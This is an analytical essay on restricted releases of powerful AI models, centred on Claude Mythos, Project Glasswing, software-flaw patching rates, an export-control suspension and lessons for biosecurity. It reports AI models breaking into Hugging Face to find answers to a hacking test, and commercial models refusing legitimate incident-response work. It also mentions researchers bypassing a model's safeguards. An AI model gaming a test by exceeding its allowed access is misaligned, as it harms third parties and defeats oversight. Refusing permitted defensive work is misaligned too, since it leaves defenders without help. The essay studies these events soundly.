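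The proposal therefore withstands the objection for data that does not yet exist, is expensive to produce, and comes from a few laboratories that accept the same rules. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote it, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". Such limits would hinder an amateur, who has no way to repeat the experiments, but a government with its own virologists could repeat them.

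### Why a state is different

The experiments on filtering and on novices measure how a restriction changes the resources or skill a task requires. Researchers can estimate this for amateurs because they can recruit similar people as participants. They could do the same for experts by timing trained virologists on harmless tasks with and without a particular model. This would be worth doing because an expert can recognise bad advice and may gain more from a good model than a novice does.

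Researchers cannot run a controlled experiment that withholds a dataset from real weapons programmes. Volunteers in a study have to use what the researchers provide, while a state can hire experts, run its own experiments, steal what it lacks and keep trying for years. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis which concluded that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state programme because they cannot block it. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on judgement about how states behave, not on experiments.

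Knowing exactly how much time a model saves is not enough to determine how long withholding it would delay a state. Suppose a model would shorten one part of a weapons project from twelve months to six, while another part takes three years regardless. Withholding the model would delay the weapon by six months if the state has to finish the first part before starting the second, but not at all if it can do both at once. An experiment could measure the six months saved, but outsiders would need to know the state's plans to tell which case applies.

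## The restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start by restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The release is the most direct observation yet of a defender-first window, which researchers can't study through randomised trials. Anthropic said the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations joined them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

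Anthropic accepted the first two premises of the replication argument. Its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". The company concluded that defenders had to start at once, not that holding the model back was pointless. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reported that people at Anthropic expected such capabilities to be widely available in six to 18 months. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months.

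Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the launch that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, also for a limited release. Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore do little to slow OpenAI.

### When the window closed

GPT-5.5 is the earliest model that may have matched Mythos. On 30 April the software developer Willison (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the two comparable and that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on the institute's expert-level tasks. By this measure, the window before a match lasted about three weeks.

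However, the institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and Glasswing partners had a stronger one. When UK AISI tested a newer version, it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times and never completed Cooling Tower. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference well, so Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests. It put the partners' version about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range three to 13) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five). GPT-5.5 was therefore probably weaker, but the ranges overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, came out in July and beat Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting known flaws, according to SC Media.

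Anthropic itself put a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but it has safeguards that block most requests related to hacking. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. If the safeguards worked, the public got the model's other abilities while the partners kept their head start in security.

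Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos. AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as modestly better than Mythos Preview. So by November, anyone with enough hardware could run a model at least roughly as good as the one Anthropic had withheld in April.

| Possible end of the window | Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on sale and level with an early Mythos Preview | 30 April | 3 weeks |
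| Fable 5 on sale, with safeguards | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 ahead of Mythos Preview on one test | July | 3 to 4 months |
| Open-weight match for Mythos 5 | November | 7 months |

The last date matters most for criminals. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on American models to measure their full ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. An attacker who used GPT-5.5 in May had to get past refusals and risk losing the account, while one who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro faces neither problem. For a state with its own advanced models, the window may have been shorter than any of these dates suggests or never have existed.

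The seven-month lag is at the upper end of the four to seven months that AISI had measured for earlier models. It is also within Anthropic's forecasts, although closed rivals arrived sooner than the company expected. Nobody knows whether Moonshot would have caught up faster if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview openly in April.

### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, including 400 rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

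Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. It was early to judge that rate, because many of the reports were only a few weeks old and the security industry usually allows 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw.

The November figures were not much better. The table covers flaws of every severity in open-source projects. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

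| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and counted about 23 a week as patched. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is smaller, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, and some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check describe flaws that do not exist. However, a patch protects nobody until users install it, and the dashboard does not count installations.

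By the time an open-weight model matched Mythos, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That is a poor result for seven months' notice, but the patches removed hundreds of flaws that attackers might have found, and the partners fixed an unknown number in their own products.

### Why patching became the limit

Finding software flaws used to be slow, skilled work. Mythos Preview found one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. A model can search thousands of programs at once, but most of the steps after a flaw is found still depend on people.

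Before a flaw is reported to a program's maintainers, somebody has to reproduce it, decide how serious it is, and check whether a fix already exists. Anthropic hired six security firms to do this. By November, Mythos and related models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. They confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Anthropic says many other confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

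The maintainer then has to understand the report, design a patch that breaks nothing else, and release it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and other people using AI had already flooded them with worthless reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this average presumably leaves out flaws that are still unpatched.

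Companies fixing their own code can skip much of this. They do not have to persuade a stranger that a flaw is real or agree on a date for publishing it, and they can tell paid staff to drop other work. Anthropic's clearest evidence comes from Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. Businesses used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic sells the product and did not say how serious these flaws were, so the comparison with open-source projects is rough. These customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, so their speed came from controlling the code rather than from early access to the best model.

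In Commey's head-start formula, the defenders' speed covers all the work between getting access and having working protection. Mythos Preview greatly shortened the first stage, finding flaws, which helped most where the software's owner could do the remaining work alone. Anthropic recognised this in June, when it added about 150 organisations and said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. About 200 had them, although one partner's patch can protect millions of users.

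### How far to trust the figures

Almost all these numbers come from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe its model is powerful and carefully managed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that the company was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial remedy, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets readers check later that nobody has altered the record but cannot prove that the flaw is real.

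In September, Garrity (2026) reviewed the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an article for VulnCheck, which sells data on which software flaws to fix first. VulnCheck gains if customers decide that a long list of AI findings is of little use without such data, and the article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. The article's headline figure is that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of 26,153 findings. This is a harsh measure, because nobody had yet reported most of those findings to a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the findings that the ledger listed as reported.

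Garrity's point about severity is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's own figures from May also support Garrity's point. When outside reviewers checked flaws that the model had rated as serious, they agreed on 62% of them. The partners' count of 10,000 may be similarly inflated if they relied on the model's ratings.

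Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed 202, and that Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. The withdrawals prove little, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that staff also withdraw an entry when they replace it with an edited version. But Anthropic acknowledges on the same page that many reported findings were duplicates, so it lowered three of its totals in November. The records were evidently less reliable than their exact numbers make them look.

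Garrity found that maintainers had already patched at least 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had discovered these independently. An attacker could have done the same while the flaws waited for review.

Experts also disagree about whether defenders needed Mythos Preview to find flaws. The security company AISLE showed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had announced, although it gave the models the relevant pieces of code. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is locating a weak point among millions of lines. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, but only one was a real vulnerability. Epoch AI concludes that the model's large advance was in writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack, and that its lead in finding flaws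 is less certain. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but the increase might be due as much to $100 million of free searching as to a better model.

This distinction favours the restriction, because attackers need exploits and defenders can often fix flaws without them. A working exploit does help defenders in one way, by proving that a flaw is real, which saves time checking it. A company could therefore help everyone find flaws but let only vetted users write exploits with its model, though in practice it is hard to build safeguards that separate the two.

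### Whether restriction helped worse actors

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. They also have more reason to adopt new tools because they are currently losing, whereas skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation. He expects attackers to avoid hosted models that monitor them and use open-weight models instead, which are only a few months behind, so he concludes that restricting hosted models mostly hurts defenders.

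Saxe wants companies to keep some protections. He recommends wide access to hosted models "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response", which is close to how Anthropic released Fable 5. The disagreement is mainly about how much the safeguards should block and how long the public should wait for access.

The patching figures support him on companies that control their own code, since those without access in April could probably have fixed more flaws with it. They count against him on volunteer-run projects, where more searching would have added to a queue that maintainers were already asking Anthropic to shorten. His argument that skilled attackers already succeed also leaves out unskilled ones, who gain most from a model that does the difficult work for them. If open-weight models are a few months behind, restricting the best hosted models keeps their abilities from unskilled attackers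 for a few months, and a defender-first window is meant to provide only that delay.

Saxe also thinks American companies should release stronger open-weight models, because otherwise much of the democratic world's software will run on models under China's indirect control. He considers this dependence a far greater danger than the help such releases would give attackers, but offers no estimate of either. Dependence grows more dangerous over years, while a released model helps attackers immediately, so a company could accept his reasoning and still wait for the most urgent patches before releasing a model.

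The July attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence for his view of safeguards. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and left investigators with more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyze. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the commercial models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), GLM-5.2 then helped the company finish in hours what would usually take days, without sending stolen passwords or attack records outside the company's own machines.

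The restriction hindered the defender without helping the attackers, which were OpenAI's own models searching Hugging Face's data for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Neither a restricted release nor an open one would have prevented the attack, because the danger arose inside the company that built the models.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack. The other remedy is to verify defenders in advance. Anthropic already had a programme that exempted approved security professionals from some safeguards, and in October it expanded this into three levels of access. Such verification suits a large company with a security team, but a small business may not think of applying until somebody has broken in.

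So far there is little sign that attackers overwhelmed defenders while these models were spreading. Saxe wrote in July that AI had mostly improved familiar tactics such as phishing. By 30 October, Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a wave of newly disclosed critical flaws that people were calling "Black October", and reports that emergency responders were under strain. He also thought the system might be working as it should, since disclosed flaws can be fixed. The wave came before Moonshot had to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is weak evidence of what attackers will do with an open-weight model of matching capability.

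### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular AI model.

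According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company later learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. This raised the question of how much the bypass added to what people could already do.

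Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested this by giving the same task to other models already on sale. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk. This is a much better argument than a forecast that others will catch up, because Anthropic tested what other models could already do. But Anthropic was losing sales while the order lasted, and the government published no evidence that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

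The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Hugging Face ran into refusals less than three weeks later. The new filter may not have been responsible, because Fable 5 had blocked many legitimate requests from the start and Opus refused too.

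Nobody had agreed beforehand how dangerous a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model, or what would justify restoring it. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but a company cannot measure such alignment. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the lack of a set process as the most important lesson of the episode. Anthropic objected that applying the standard it faced to everyone would stop all new releases, though it supports giving the government power to block unsafe ones under clear rules.

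Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale for judging such bypasses. It would score how far a bypass takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The first score measures marginal risk, and its weakness is that it changes as existing tools improve. A bypass that exposed Mythos 5's full hacking ability would have scored very high in June but lower in November, after an open-weight model had caught up.

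Nationality was a poor test of who would misuse the model. The order's terms would have let an American criminal keep access while cutting off a foreign hospital's security team. The order also took Mythos 5 from the defenders whom Project Glasswing was meant to help, and foreign partners waited longer than American ones to get it back. They could presumably still use Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. Anthropic could restore a hosted model within a day, so if officials could not tell how serious the bypass was, a pause of a few days to run the comparison would have been a reasonable precaution. But the comparison took little more than giving other models the same task, so it is hard to see why the pause needed to last 18 days.

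### What carries over to biology

A software company can write a patch once, test it the same week and copy it to every customer for almost nothing, but a vaccine has to be given to each person separately. Even the COVID-19 vaccine, which was developed unusually quickly, would have come too late for a seven-month window like that of Mythos.

Discovery is also less useful to defenders in biology than in software. If a researcher privately reports a browser flaw to Mozilla, Mozilla can remove it, but nobody can do the same for a researcher who finds a change that would make a virus more dangerous. The software industry's 90-day rule works because a maintainer can usually use the time to prepare a fix. In biology, such a deadline would often expire with no countermeasure ready. The botulinum toxin reported in 2013 was an exception, because an existing antitoxin turned out to work against it.

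Giving selected biologists early access to a model with dangerous biological capabilities would therefore achieve less than Project Glasswing did, and the case for restricting those capabilities for longer is stronger.

The experience with patching does carry over to biology in one respect. Defenders moved fastest where one organisation could find and fix a weakness without waiting for anyone else. The nearest equivalent is a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA. If a model reveals a dangerous sequence that the company's software would miss, its engineers can update the software themselves and apply the improved check to every later order. Giving these companies early access could be quite useful, at least if their competitors screen orders too.
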